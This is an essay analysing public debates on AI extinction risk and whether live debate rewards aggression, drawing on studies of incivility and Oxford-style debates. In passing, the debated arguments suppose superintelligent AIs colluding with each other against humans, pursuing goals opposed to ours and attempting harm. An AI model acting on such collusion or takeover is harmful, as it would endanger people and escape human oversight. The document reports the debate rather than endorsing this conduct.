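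People who followed the debate disagreed about whether refuting one premise is enough to refute the extreme scenario, in which an AI kills everyone. One argued that it is, because the scenario requires an AI that has goals, keeps them stable, improves itself rapidly and has the means to kill, although lesser disasters remain possible. Another replied that only the means really matter, since anyone who builds something capable of killing everybody should worry about it whatever its goals are.

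Hotz said perhaps five times that he and Yudkowsky agreed there would be no foom. Yudkowsky kept answering that he did expect something like it, but that his conclusion did not depend on it. A debate should clear up this kind of confusion, but at least one viewer still came away with it. The post *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* faults Yudkowsky for supposing that there was no disagreement about foom, which is close to what he had repeatedly denied.

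### The prisoner's dilemma

Late in the debate, the two men settled on the game theory question of whether the most powerful AIs would work together. Yudkowsky had said that if they did, no number of humans and helpful AIs could beat them. Hotz asked why they would. Humans fight wars against each other, and he expected AIs to do the same.

The argument depended on the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who care only about their own scores will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Hotz said that AIs could never reliably avoid this outcome,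 and that he and Yudkowsky had found the crux of their whole disagreement. Yudkowsky said that superintelligent AIs would badly want to avoid it and would be clever enough to find a way.

Hotz had a decent point. The next day, on his blog, geohot, he acknowledged that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had shown that a certain kind of program can escape the prisoner's dilemma. Each program reads the other's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will too. But Hotz thought this had little to do with complex systems that must act in limited time, and he was 99% sure that such systems could not do it. He added that source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with. A safety-minded reader of notes on the debate added that a program would also need a way to verify that the code it reads is the code the other side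 is running.

Hotz could be right about all of this without anybody being safer. When Patel asked him during the debate why it would save us, Hotz did not have much of an answer. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that AIs which cannot cooperate with each other need not be friendly to humans, and that even without unbreakable pacts they might negotiate far better than people do. Hotz ended by describing AIs that fight each other endlessly over resources and said he was fine with that, though people caught in such a war would probably fare badly.

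Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the detour. He had argued at length that AIs would cooperate with each other and not with us. A sympathetic commentator thought that Hotz and many others would find this hard to believe, and that the case for danger did not depend on it. By defending the claim, Yudkowsky invited Hotz to attack it, and they spent the last part of the debate on a question that would not have won Hotz the debate even if he was right about it.

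### What Hotz wrote the next day

In his post on geohot, Hotz guessed that the crux of the disagreement was instead whether AIs will look more like formal systems, whose behaviour can follow from proofs, or like "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside today's models. He expects the second, more or less forever. This explains his view of the prisoner's dilemma, since it is hard to prove things about programs that nobody can read. But in his closing remarks on stage, he had said that he came to argue against foom within ten years. In two days, Hotz had given three different answers about what would change his mind.

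His post also shows that a live exchange can be an unreliable test of an argument. On stage, Hotz had said that designing diamond nanobots was a hard search problem. Yudkowsky repeatedly asked why, and Hotz more or less repeated that it couldn't be done, so by the definition above he left the claim undefended. He gave a reason in the post. Nobody expects even a superintelligence to crack AES, a standard encryption method, by searching for the key, so other searches may stay hard too. The reason isn't very strong, because cryptographers designed AES specifically to defeat such searches and nobody designed chemistry that way. Still, Hotz had an argument that the audience didn't hear.

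Yudkowsky and Hotz disagreed in their debate about how close the human brain is to the *Landauer limit*, the smallest amount of energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. If the brain already works close to that limit, machines have less room to improve on it. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the limit requires, while Hotz said that humans might already be at it. They exchanged figures for a while without settling the question.

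Hotz repeated the claim in his post, but he also put the computing power of all humans together at 160,000 zettaflops, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a second, which is about 2 × 10¹⁶ for each of eight billion people. At body temperature, the Landauer limit is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At that limit, a brain running on 20 watts could erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or more than 300,000 for every operation in Hotz's estimate. Even if each operation takes a thousand erasures, the brain uses hundreds of times more energy than the limit requires. Hotz's own estimate is evidence against the claim, but no viewer could have worked that out during the debate.

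He also made his case on timing more clearly in the post. By his estimate, all the machines in the world had 2 zettaflops, about 16 doublings short of the human total, and their computing power was doubling about every four years. That would put the crossover more than sixty years away. A critic can question whether people will really go on making chips at that pace, but Yudkowsky never got a claim that specific to challenge on stage.

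The blogger Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, thought Hotz had lost because it was hard to say afterwards what he had argued. With some effort, Miessler reconstructed two claims: that people will have time to adjust, and that AIs have no reason to develop goals opposed to ours. Yudkowsky replied to the second that having goals is an advantage which evolving systems tend to pick up, and Miessler considered this reply completely solid. He criticized the debate as a whole because the speakers kept restating their positions on a disagreement and never stopped to decide whether they had resolved it.

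Miessler also objected to Yudkowsky's case that early attempts by AIs to do harm would probably fail, or at least be conspicuous, and that governments would then crack down before anything worse happened. He was surprised that Yudkowsky's critics didn't raise this objection more often. Whether or not he is right, a debate can only test the arguments that someone raises. Hotz also tended to change the subject once Yudkowsky had given a standard reply, sometimes when the reply was weak and another question might have seriously weakened his case.

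### Shapira and e/acc on an X Space, September 2023

Liron Shapira argued with e/acc supporters for nearly four hours the following month. Bayeslord joined after the first hour, and Verdon came in about ten minutes later. When Shapira republished the recording in December 2025, his chapter titles listed many topics, including when a tool becomes an agent, whether a 10-megabyte AI virus is possible, whether an off button would work, and mathematical objections involving eigenvalues. The group changed the subject about every twelve minutes on average.

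A list of subjects doesn't show who gave way on any of them. Shapira had good reason to advertise a concession from Verdon, but his description of the episode doesn't mention one. He writes instead that Verdon has been "too chicken" to debate him since. This is weak evidence that nobody's position collapsed in a way that was still worth boasting about two years later, because the description is short and Shapira may have preferred the taunt.

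The format would have made it hard to notice an argument collapsing. A single opponent who says that AI progress is unpredictable and later that it is certain to go well has contradicted himself, but if two members of a group say these things an hour apart, neither has to answer for the other. Numerical estimates do not always expose a weak argument either. One chapter title includes a 5% probability of doom by GPT-5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without catastrophe, but anyone who gave that estimate considered this outcome 95% likely, so it is only weak evidence against the estimate.

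Shapira identifies a claim that a good debate might expose as weak. He says e/acc supporters think AI is unlikely to doom humanity because that would make it an exception to their rule that faster technology is always best. They would surely put it differently, but a rule with no exceptions is easy to test in public, since an opponent only has to name one technology that the world was right to restrict. Connor Leahy opened with this test when he debated Verdon five months later.

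### Whether there was anything to debate

In the meantime *Forbes* had named Verdon, and several people were trying to arrange a debate with him. That December, Yudkowsky said that he and Verdon seemed to differ only over whether the outcome was good, which was in effect an objection to taking part himself. Evidence about AI cannot settle that kind of difference, so it was unclear what they would argue about.

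Yudkowsky also described a position that would have given him and Verdon a factual dispute. Someone who held it would predict that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds for their own sake, and would promise to back off if convinced that this was false. One reader replied that he believed this, with a few caveats, because he rejects the orthogonality thesis. So Yudkowsky could have had the debate he had in mind, though perhaps not with Verdon.

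Another reader replied that a debate ending with the two men agreeing about the outcomes might be quite valuable. Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles apparently did not want humanity to disappear, and some of them may not have known what Verdon, the movement's founder, thought about it. If he had said plainly on stage that he accepted the loss of humanity, they could have decided whether they still wanted the label. This would show listeners what he is committed to, which many of them would care about more than a flaw in his physics. It would not expose a weak argument, though, because he would not have abandoned any position by openly accepting that consequence.

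Yudkowsky also probably misunderstood Verdon's position. Besides claiming that markets would not produce a murderous AI, the e/acc manifesto tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning AI that is very capable but has no experiences, because conscious minds will have a thermodynamic or evolutionary advantage over it. One reader identified this prediction as a central point of disagreement. Others pointed out that neither side had much evidence.

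If the prediction is wrong, Verdon's programme could end the consciousness he wants to spread to the stars, and so fail on his own terms. An advocate could press him on that without first persuading him to care about human beings in particular. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to choose the topic of a debate with Verdon carefully, but it does not show that there is nothing to debate with him.

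### The debates Verdon turned down

The reports that Verdon backed out of debating Dan Hendrycks and refused to debate Patel come from a commentator on the safety side who dislikes Verdon's online conduct. The commentator doesn't say why Verdon backed out of the Hendrycks debate. Verdon had been eager to appear on Patel's podcast, but when Patel proposed a debate, Verdon accused him of being a crypto grifter who wanted to promote worthless coins. The commentator found this accusation absurd, but it was the closest Verdon came to giving a reason for refusing.

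Verdon's side looks better if one counts the debates he accepted. He argued with Nathan Labenz on Moment of Zen in March 2023 and with Shapira that September. When he turned Patel down, he said he would instead debate Leahy, one of the harshest critics he could have picked. A prediction market put the chance of that debate at 83%, and it took place. He has also debated Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who wants a more careful kind of acceleration that avoids concentrating power or losing control of AI. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* appeared on a show run by Andreessen's investment firm, where Verdon was presumably comfortable.

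Verdon's refusals to debate don't show that his arguments are weak, though some advocates take them as a sign of it. Creationists wrongly concluded that biologists who wouldn't debate them had weak arguments. People turn down debates because of the host, the format, the time required or a personal quarrel, and a refusal leaves the audience with no debate to judge.

### Leahy and Verdon, early 2024

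Leahy and Verdon talked for almost three hours, and the chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) shows roughly how they used the time. They spent the first quarter of an hour on whether any technology should be banned, then eight minutes on leaded petrol, a poisonous product that companies sold for decades. They reached AI itself after an hour and moved on to war and global competition about five minutes later. The longest chapter, at 36 minutes, is about institutions and regulation.

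For roughly the first two hours, Leahy did most of the questioning, and the main subject was Verdon's accelerationist views. In the debate with Hotz, the roles were reversed. Leahy tried to get Verdon to state his ultimate goal and then asked what would follow if someone pursued it to the limit.

The best-known example concerns the *false vacuum*. Some physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, it could in principle collapse into a lower one, and the collapse would spread at close to the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. According to one viewer's record of the exchange, Leahy remarked that e/acc turned out not to be about maximising entropy. Verdon said it was about maximising free energy, the energy available to do work. Leahy asked whether e/acc should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum.

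The viewer who wrote this down was furious and called it bad faith. Nobody in e/acc wants to destroy the universe, and most people's goals sound mad if someone takes one sentence to the extreme. Another viewer, who thought Leahy had debated very poorly overall, defended him on this point. Verdon had written a great deal about a "thermodynamic god" and claimed support from physics, including a result about energy fluctuations called the Crooks theorem. Someone who derives goals from physics can reasonably expect questions about what other goals physics would imply.

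The second viewer has the better argument. If Verdon would refuse to collapse the vacuum, he must value something besides free energy, and then physics alone can't determine what people should do. He briefly admitted during the debate that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. This concession matters because the founders derive their programme from a supposed tendency of the universe. Once other values count, Verdon has to argue for fast AI development by weighing its benefits against its dangers. But the admission was easy to miss, and a viewer who thought the question was a trick may not have paid attention to the answer.

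### Motte and bailey

The safety-side commentator, who took timestamped notes on the whole debate, was surprised by how reasonable Verdon could be. Verdon often acknowledged trade-offs, and his view of how the world works was close to Leahy's, as Leahy observed. He also asked Leahy questions that the commentator thought were excellent and that Leahy often could not answer well. Verdon and Leahy both said afterwards that it had been a good discussion.

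But Verdon would make a reasonable, modest claim, switch to a much bolder one a minute later, and sometimes go back and forth several times. Philosophers call this pattern *motte and bailey*. The speaker defends a modest claim when someone challenges him and returns to the bold one when the challenge ends. Verdon several times used phrases like "all we are saying is" before a mild proposal, although he had said much more than that a few minutes earlier. Both debaters called this kind of move "bait and switch".

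A speaker uses a motte and bailey when they make a bold claim, qualify it when challenged, and later return to it as if they had never qualified it. Qualifying a bold claim is honest in itself, and almost everyone does it in conversation. To catch the return, a listener has to remember what the speaker said before, during and after the challenge, possibly over half an hour. The commentator did this with notes. Someone listening while driving to work would probably just think Verdon was a sensible man with a few wild ideas, unless Leahy read Verdon's earlier words back to him.

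A written record makes weak arguments easier to spot. Machine Learning Street Talk had the Society Library, an organisation that maps public disputes, chart the debate's claims and counterclaims side by side. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* had expressed a wish for something similar after that debate. Such a map can expose a weak argument that the audience missed, but only to the few people interested enough to consult it.

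### What happened on Twitter afterwards

The largest shift came after the recording ended. Verdon complained on Twitter that Leahy had been grandstanding, which is arguable, and invited Yudkowsky to debate him next. He then went back to posting memes and insults, and accused Leahy of calling for violence.

The accusation had some basis. Leahy, whose combative public persona worries some people on his own side, had been arguing that society has to limit competition and that the state ultimately backs up such limits with force. It is a standard idea in political theory that citizens give up violence against each other and the state keeps armed police to enforce the rules. This applies to tax law as much as to any law about AI. Leahy did not threaten anyone or encourage attacks on people.

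Verdon's reaction at the time is the best evidence that he understood this. On stage he said Leahy had made a mistake in putting it that way, but he showed no real alarm and the conversation carried on. The commentator agreed, since Leahy did not need the remark to make his point and it gave Verdon something to use later. In later posts, Verdon presented a statement about what governments do as an incitement to individuals.

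Anyone who watched the debate could compare Verdon's accusation with what Leahy had said and how calmly Verdon had taken it. By that test, the debate exposed the accusation as weak quite thoroughly. But Verdon made it on Twitter, where followers could read it in a few seconds, while checking it meant finding the right minute in a three-hour recording.

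## Whether live debate rewards aggression

Verdon was civil on stage with Leahy and saved his insults for Twitter. Advocates who avoid live debate often expect worse behaviour on stage. They say a debater who interrupts, insults people and makes one quick assertion after another will get more attention than one who argues carefully, or look more like the winner, with less effort.

The part about effort is easy to accept. Scott's creationists could fit a dozen false claims into a few minutes. If a scientist needs two minutes to answer each one, the answers take 24 minutes, more than one side usually gets in a whole discussion. The scientist also has to know all twelve answers, which is harder than remembering the claims. Insults take even less effort, because they contain nothing to refute.

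It is harder to say whether aggression helps a debater, because debaters want different things. A debater may want *attention*, which means that people watch, share clips and remember him. He may want *audience agreement*, which means that more listeners hold his view after the debate than before it. He may also want *control of the agenda*, which means that the debate is mostly about his subjects and his opponent does most of the answering. The same behaviour can help with one of these goals and hurt another. Someone who shouts a false accusation for an hour controls the agenda and may draw many viewers, but he may persuade nobody. An advocate who wants a new law needs people to agree with him, whereas attention can be enough for an online personality.

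### Yudkowsky and 47F, May 2026

47F, who called himself the director of an AI lab, had spent weeks on Twitter saying Yudkowsky was chicken and backing out. He first offered $5,000 to anyone who would debate him. Shapira volunteered, and 47F was considering him when Yudkowsky became available for $10,000.

In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, Shapira (2026) told his livestream audience that Yudkowsky did not need the money but thought people should have some way to show they really wanted a debate, and that $10,000 seemed a good threshold. This was Shapira's own interpretation. Escrow.com already held the money and would release it as long as Yudkowsky showed up.

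A payment like this shows that the challenger badly wants the event to happen, but not that he wants to argue, since someone who only wants a public quarrel with a famous opponent might pay just as much. 47F had already given some hints that he wanted a quarrel. He donated $100 to Shapira's show with a note saying "Cuz I Dumb", called the two men "Yud the Stud" and "Liron the Lion", and predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording. One Twitter user said he would want ten times the fee to debate 47F.

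Shapira scheduled the recording for Monday 4 May on his personal YouTube channel, though viewers generally treated it as an episode of Doom Debates. 47F opened with "I forfeit. I lose," and declared the debate over, but the conversation continued for about fifty more minutes.

47F mostly wanted to talk about violence. Early on, the two men discussed whom Yudkowsky would authorise to kill 47F. 47F also demanded that Yudkowsky disavow attacks on people who work on AI, and Yudkowsky did so immediately and then several more times. 47F replied that Yudkowsky would still be to blame if somebody who believed his warnings hurt a researcher. That fear was plausible a few weeks after the attack on Sam Altman's house. But by that standard, a doctor who says that cigarettes kill people would be to blame for an attack on a tobacco executive.

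According to a commenter on defenderofthebasic who had listened to the recording, 47F said he arranged the debate in order to pay Yudkowsky. He believed that paying him would let him restrict what Yudkowsky said about AI, on grounds of "trade libel and commercial disparagement", which are legal claims over false statements that damage a business. It is hard to see how this could work, since by Shapira's account the contract only required Yudkowsky to turn up. Yudkowsky said at the end that capitalists try to make agreements that leave both parties better off, and that he didn't think he and 47F had been doing that.

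47F raised some arguments about AI but left the audience to find much of the support for them. He told viewers to "ask your clanker" (slang for an AI) who disagreed with Yudkowsky and why, and how *reflexivity* breaks classical decision theory. Reflexivity is a real problem, since making a decision can change the probabilities that the decision depends on. But Yudkowsky has worked on it for years, and telling viewers to look it up gave him no definite argument to answer. Still, 47F's quick remarks included a valid correction to something Yudkowsky said about the mathematics inside language models, and Yudkowsky conceded the slip.

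The best exchange on AI shows that answering a claim takes more effort than asserting it. 47F said that the future is unpredictable, so Yudkowsky had no basis for confidently predicting extinction. Yudkowsky compared this to a lottery, where nobody knows which numbers will come up, so anyone can be confident that a particular ticket will lose. He thinks that nobody can tell what strange aims a superintelligence would end up with, but that few of the possible aims would let people survive. A more careful opponent might have asked why aims that spare humanity should be as rare as winning tickets.

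*Please be serious*, a post asking Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public, describes 47F interrupting, yelling and swearing. Yudkowsky also repeatedly interrupted 47F's long speeches, and 47F used this against him. Shapira mostly stepped in only to make them take turns, which neither reliably did. Shapira had good reason to hold back, since he is a well-known advocate himself and 47F had already accused him of planning to bury the recording. But because he held back, whoever was more willing to talk over the other got to speak.

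By the end of that week Yudkowsky wanted a second round, according to the chapter titles Shapira (2026) lists in *Doom Debates!* for a follow-up stream. Other chapters covered 47F's legal theory, Yudkowsky's steampunk outfit, and what the host called his "Jerry Springer Moment", after the American talk show known for its fights.

### What 47F gained

47F got attention. Shapira noticed people following his account because of the debate before it was even recorded, and he spent close to half an hour on the aftermath the next Friday. He said he had only ever withheld a recorded debate when it was with someone unknown and the result was something nobody would care to watch. 47F was unknown too, but people would watch a debate with Yudkowsky. Later in May, Shapira told viewers, perhaps half joking, that anyone could jump the queue under the "same rules as Eliezer" by paying $10,000 for a whole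 episode.

It is less clear that aggression earned the attention. Shapira attributed the early excitement to Yudkowsky's name, and a polite stranger with $10,000 might have had the same debate and nearly the same audience. 47F had to pay for his debate, whereas Hotz got one because people already knew who he was. Much of the commentary afterwards was also about Yudkowsky, especially his clothes and whether he should have accepted. 47F was still known only by his handle, which even the host had trouble remembering.

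47F did much better at controlling the agenda. He forfeited the debate over whether AI is dangerous and used the rest of the hour for his complaints. Yudkowsky had to repeatedly explain his views on violence, which he has published many times, to someone who had apparently not read them. One commenter on defenderofthebasic argued that people were wrong to judge the event as a debate. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's extreme certainty had endangered AI researchers by making them out to be worse than Hitler, and that 47F was making a public demand in response. Judged that way, 47F partly succeeded, since Yudkowsky condemned violence on the record, though he would have done that anyway.

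Nobody polled the audience before and after, so the only evidence on agreement is what people chose to write. *Please be serious* concedes that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison, but agrees with 47F's suggestion that accepting the debate may have been the mistake. The concession is stronger evidence because *Please be serious* considers Yudkowsky a poor spokesman in general. Several readers of defenderofthebasic also blamed 47F more than Yudkowsky. One said 47F was under-researched and talked too much. Another thought Yudkowsky had correctly guessed what sort of conversation it would be and treated it accordingly. The reader who explained the payment scheme thought 47F was the first to give up on a real debate, and could have had an interesting conversation, even with a man in a silly hat, if he had read a little beforehand.

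These readings are compatible, because Yudkowsky could have looked better than 47F and still done worse than if he had declined to debate. However, the comments come from people who already followed the dispute closely, so we can't infer from them what a newcomer thought after five minutes of shouting.

The case is also a poor guide to e/acc because 47F, unlike Verdon, had no movement to embarrass. It does show that one determined person can dominate an hour of live debate if the moderator lets him, even after paying a substantial sum to prove he is serious.

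### The same charge in a civil debate

Less than three weeks earlier, Shapira had debated the charge of violence himself, in an argument with Alioto over Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. Alioto, an engineer who had worked at Microsoft and Google, thought Yudkowsky's words had helped bring about the attack on Altman's house. He and 47F made much the same accusation, each in a live conversation with Shapira present.

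Shapira's debate with Alioto got much further. According to Shapira's chapter list, they discussed what would follow if the United Nations voted for a treaty, whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of "airstrikes", and how Alioto would rewrite the article. An advocate could learn something from these questions. Shapira completely disagreed with Alioto's reading of Yudkowsky but thanked him for an "extremely respectful and good-faith debate".

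The debate with Lumpenspace, which Shapira published the same week as the one with 47F, had a similar tone. According to Shapira, they spent about eight minutes near the end identifying the cruxes of their disagreement. Many people would find Lumpenspace's calm about AI replacing humanity more offensive than anything 47F said.

So neither the live format nor the subject makes people aggressive. The comparison is imperfect, because Shapira took part in the civil debates but only moderated the other one. The civil debates also had critics. Shapira mentioned that some people considered his recent episodes about violence low in quality. As far as he mentioned on air, none of his civil guests that spring brought him the rush of notifications that came with the announcement of Yudkowsky and 47F, so the attention may still have gone to the wrong event.

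### Rudeness and trust

Political scientists have tried to separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of disagreement. For *The New Videomalaise*, Mutz and Reeves (2005) produced a political talk show with actors. They made two versions, one polite and one rude, in which the actors disagreed to the same extent. Volunteers, some with electrodes attached, watched the two versions, according to *In Your Face*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the research.

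In three laboratory experiments by Mutz and Reeves, polite disagreement did not harm viewers' attitudes towards politics and politicians, but rude disagreement reduced their political trust. Mutz and Reeves attribute this to people's strong expectations about how to disagree politely face to face, which televised arguments often violate. They write that much political television "effectively promotes viewer interest, but at the expense of political trust".

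This is good evidence that rudeness attracts attention. It does not directly measure agreement, because a viewer can distrust politicians more without changing her mind about a policy. An advocate should still worry about the result, because the trust that fell was trust in politics generally, so a polite debater may also lose some trust when an opponent is rude. An uncommitted viewer who watches an advocate and an accelerationist shout at each other could easily decide that nobody who talks about AI is credible.

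Mutz also found that rude politicians lost more trust among people who avoid conflict than among those who enjoy a rough debate, as The American Prospect reported. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that people with little inclination to avoid conflict showed no significant loss of trust. It adds that viewers at home choose what to watch, unlike the volunteers in the laboratory. If the people who choose live debates mostly like fights, an aggressive debater will lose less of their trust than the experiments suggest. People who dislike fights may have stopped watching, in which case a careful debater can't persuade them.

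The psychologists Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka found in 2018 that incivility lowers politicians' public approval, even among their own base. Approval is closer to agreement than trust is, but approving of a politician isn't the same as supporting a view about AI. Still, an accelerationist who wants to be liked probably can't count on rudeness to help.

In a less formal example from May 2025, the television host Piers Morgan hosted a debate between the physicist Sean Carroll and Eric Weinstein, who has his own theory of physics. The blogger defenderofthebasic argues in *Yudkowsky is not a serious researcher* that Carroll was the one debating in bad faith, because he appealed to his authority and didn't try to explain the science. To the blogger's annoyance, people on Twitter and Reddit mostly felt sorry for Carroll because Weinstein had been so mean to him. One reader of the post found it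 laughable that anybody would think Weinstein was arguing in good faith.

Weinstein seems to have lost sympathy by being mean, whichever of them is right about the physicists. This is some comfort to an advocate who expects insults from an opponent. But if the blogger is right, the audience turned against Weinstein because of his manners and learned nothing about whose physics was better, so an advocate who wins that way has not shown anyone that AI is dangerous.

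### Politicians and cable television

Politicians have become ruder on Twitter, which suggests that rudeness has some benefit for them. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the rudeness of parliamentarians' tweets from 2017 to 2022 on a scale from 0 to 3. On average, 17.3% of the tweets were mildly uncivil and 5.1% were very or extremely uncivil. Both shares rose over the period, and the second rose proportionally more.

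The politicians may be after attention, which would fit with Mutz and Reeves, but they may also be imitating each other or be angrier than they used to be. A rising rate of rudeness doesn't show what anyone gained by it, and more than three quarters of the tweets were still civil. On Twitter, unlike on a stage, the target is also not in the room and nobody is moderating.

*Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) describes programmes that are losing their internal dissent as the people on them signal that they conform. The paper proposes that this could make viewers more hostile to the other party even without any debate to watch. Cable channels need viewers, so they would presumably stage more fights between opponents if that were the surest way to hold an audience. Many viewers may prefer to watch their own side agree. An advocate choosing between a hostile debate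 and a friendly interview therefore has reason not to assume the debate will draw the larger audience.

### Debates in which the audience votes

The most direct evidence on audience agreement comes from Intelligence Squared US, a series of debates in which two teams of experts argue over a motion. Each debater has seven minutes to open and two to close, with about half an hour of discussion in between that includes questions from the moderator and the audience. Audience members vote for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", for example, the side in favour won by gaining 20 percentage points while the other side gained 5.

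*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 108 of these debates. The numbers of words and turns each side took predicted the winner no better than chance, which suggests that dominating the conversation did not persuade people. Winners took up the other side's points more than losers did, as measured by words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team then used at least twice.

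This could mean that losers had more control of the agenda, since they got the winners to talk about their points, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that the winners were picking points to attack. They had annotators read a sample of 50 apparent shared points. The other side had challenged 26 and supported only 7, while 4 were unclear and 13 turned out not to be real shared points. Both explanations can be true, because a debater who rebuts an opponent's point has let the opponent choose the subject. These audiences seem to have liked the rebuttal more than the choice of subject. If the same is true elsewhere, 47F's success in setting the agenda was not worth much.

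The effect is modest. A statistical model using these patterns of conversation predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on applause and laughter were right 60% of the time. Winning teams got more laughter during the discussion, so charm may matter too, though people also laugh more at speakers they already agree with.

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to measure how much the content of arguments matters compared with their style. They used 118 debates from the same series, including nearly all of the earlier ones, so this is a second analysis of much the same evidence. Their model divided each debate into topics and estimated whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate about the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for abolitionists however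 they phrase it.

A model using only features of style and interaction picked the winner in 66.1% of debates. Adding the strength of the topics raised the figure to 73.7%, or nine more debates out of 118. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for their own side 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers. So controlling the agenda helps in these debates, but only if the speaker has a strong topic to move to.

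This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the model learned what counts as a strong topic partly from who won. Wang and colleagues therefore asked three people to judge topics from 20 debates without seeing the results. On average they rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong and 30.1% of the losers'. They often disagreed about particular topics, but all three found more strong topics on the winning side.

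The study also found that debaters used "you" more when their arguments on a topic were weak, perhaps because they were attacking the other speakers or appealing to the audience. They used more emotionally intense words on weak topics, and more formal and concrete words on strong ones. But negative sentiment and anger words were more common on strong topics. So an advocate who thinks AI may kill everyone doesn't need to sound positive about it. Anger about a danger is different from aggression towards an opponent, and frequent use of "you" may be a rough sign of aggression.

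This evidence comes from events where a moderator enforces the rules and the audience is better educated than most. Aggression probably does worse there than it would in an X Space, and the debaters are respected experts with more to lose from a tantrum than 47F had. The results show that careful engagement can win votes in a moderated debate, but not what happens in an unmoderated one.

Stronger moderation may also help debaters admit when they are wrong. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* suggests that they don't because they have to worry about how they look to the audience. Its author looked for ways to protect the debaters' status and moderated more firmly than usual at The Curve, an AI conference where the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo debated the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and the policy writer Dean Ball debated the law professor Gabriel Weil. Shapira took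 nearly the opposite approach by letting Yudkowsky and 47F talk over each other.

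## Whether debates persuade the uncommitted

Advocates who agree to debate usually say they do it for the audience, especially its uncommitted members. This works only if uncommitted people watch and end up closer to the advocate's view than they would have been without the debate. Even a strong performance persuades nobody if the whole audience already agrees, and a debate that moves many undecided viewers toward the accelerationist's view does harm.

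### Who watches Doom Debates

In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, an appeal for donations from mid to late 2026, Shapira reports that Doom Debates gets more than 20,000 hours of viewing a month on YouTube and more than 10,000 podcast downloads. He estimates that Dwarkesh Patel's podcast gets about 25 times as much watching and listening.

In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a talk to people who make videos about AI safety, Shapira (2026) said that a typical episode of his show got about 2,000 hours of viewing. It's unclear how many people that represents, since it could mean 1,000 people watching for two hours each or 20,000 watching for six minutes. He also said that at least half of viewers leave in the first minute, so they never hear an argument. Regular viewers know what they are clicking on, which suggests that those who leave are disproportionately uncommitted.

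In the same talk, Shapira said his audience was 96% male, with 80% of it in the United States, Britain and Canada. He was unhappy about the first figure and attributed it to the online communities where people first worried about AI doom. He also praised his viewers as passionate and said they were "not just random people who don't know what they're clicking on". Passionate viewers are good for a show that depends on donations. About 70 viewers have given it more than $200,000 in total, including $150,000 from one person. But a show that wants to reach the uncommitted would benefit from more viewers who come across it by chance.

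Guests with a following outside AI may bring in some uncommitted viewers. One of the video-makers at the talk told Shapira that he had discovered the show the previous Saturday, when he watched its debate with the exercise scientist Mike Israetel. But he was already making videos about AI and put the risk of extinction or mass dystopia at 10% to 20%, so he was not a typical newcomer. Shapira has also argued the case for doom on *Dr. Phil* and on the YouTube channel Jubilee, and those appearances probably reached more undecided people than his own episodes do.

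There may also be fewer uncommitted people on Twitter than there used to be. Shapira recalled that his warnings went viral when ChatGPT was new and people were more open-minded, but that by early 2026 Twitter users had "kind of settled into their positions". The response to his own posts is weak evidence, but it fits the account of 2023 as the year many people formed their first opinions about language models.

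The guests are unlikely to be persuaded. Shapira says he tries to change their minds, but a chapter of his *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* is titled "Why guests never change their minds (and the one who did)". Many guests have published their views at length. Before debating the economics blogger Noah Smith, for example, Shapira worked through thousands of words Smith had written about AI. Guests like Smith have a reputation to protect on stage. Listeners can change their minds privately, so the guests' stubbornness is no reason to think the audience is equally stubborn.

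Shapira's stated aim is also more modest than converting viewers. He wants it to become normal for people to have thought seriously about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and preferably to put the chance at 1% or more. By that standard, a viewer who had never thought about the question and came away with a p(doom) of 5% would count as a success, although she would still disagree with him.

Shapira also thinks the choice of advocate matters. He debated George Hotz in 2023, a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did, and some people told him that Hotz had beaten Yudkowsky and then lost to Shapira. These people were following closely enough to compare the two debates, and they were judging who had won, so their opinions do not show that either debate changed what anyone believed about AI.

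### When nobody answers

Better evidence on persuasion comes from six online experiments that the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published in 2019, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. In five, people heard or read a radio discussion about vaccination against dysomeria, a disease the researchers invented, mainly for ethical reasons. The sixth was about action against climate change.

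Schmid and Betsch randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of a discussion with a science denier, who made the same two arguments in every version. In the vaccine experiments, he argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that was not 100% safe, and that people could not trust the health authorities. In one version, nobody answered him. In another, an advocate for science used *topic rebuttal*, answering a claim with facts about its subject, such as the monitoring of each batch of vaccine. In a third, the advocate used *technique rebuttal*, naming the misleading method behind a claim. He pointed out that the denier was demanding the impossible, because no medical product, not even aspirin, is completely safe. In the fourth, the advocate used both kinds of rebuttal.

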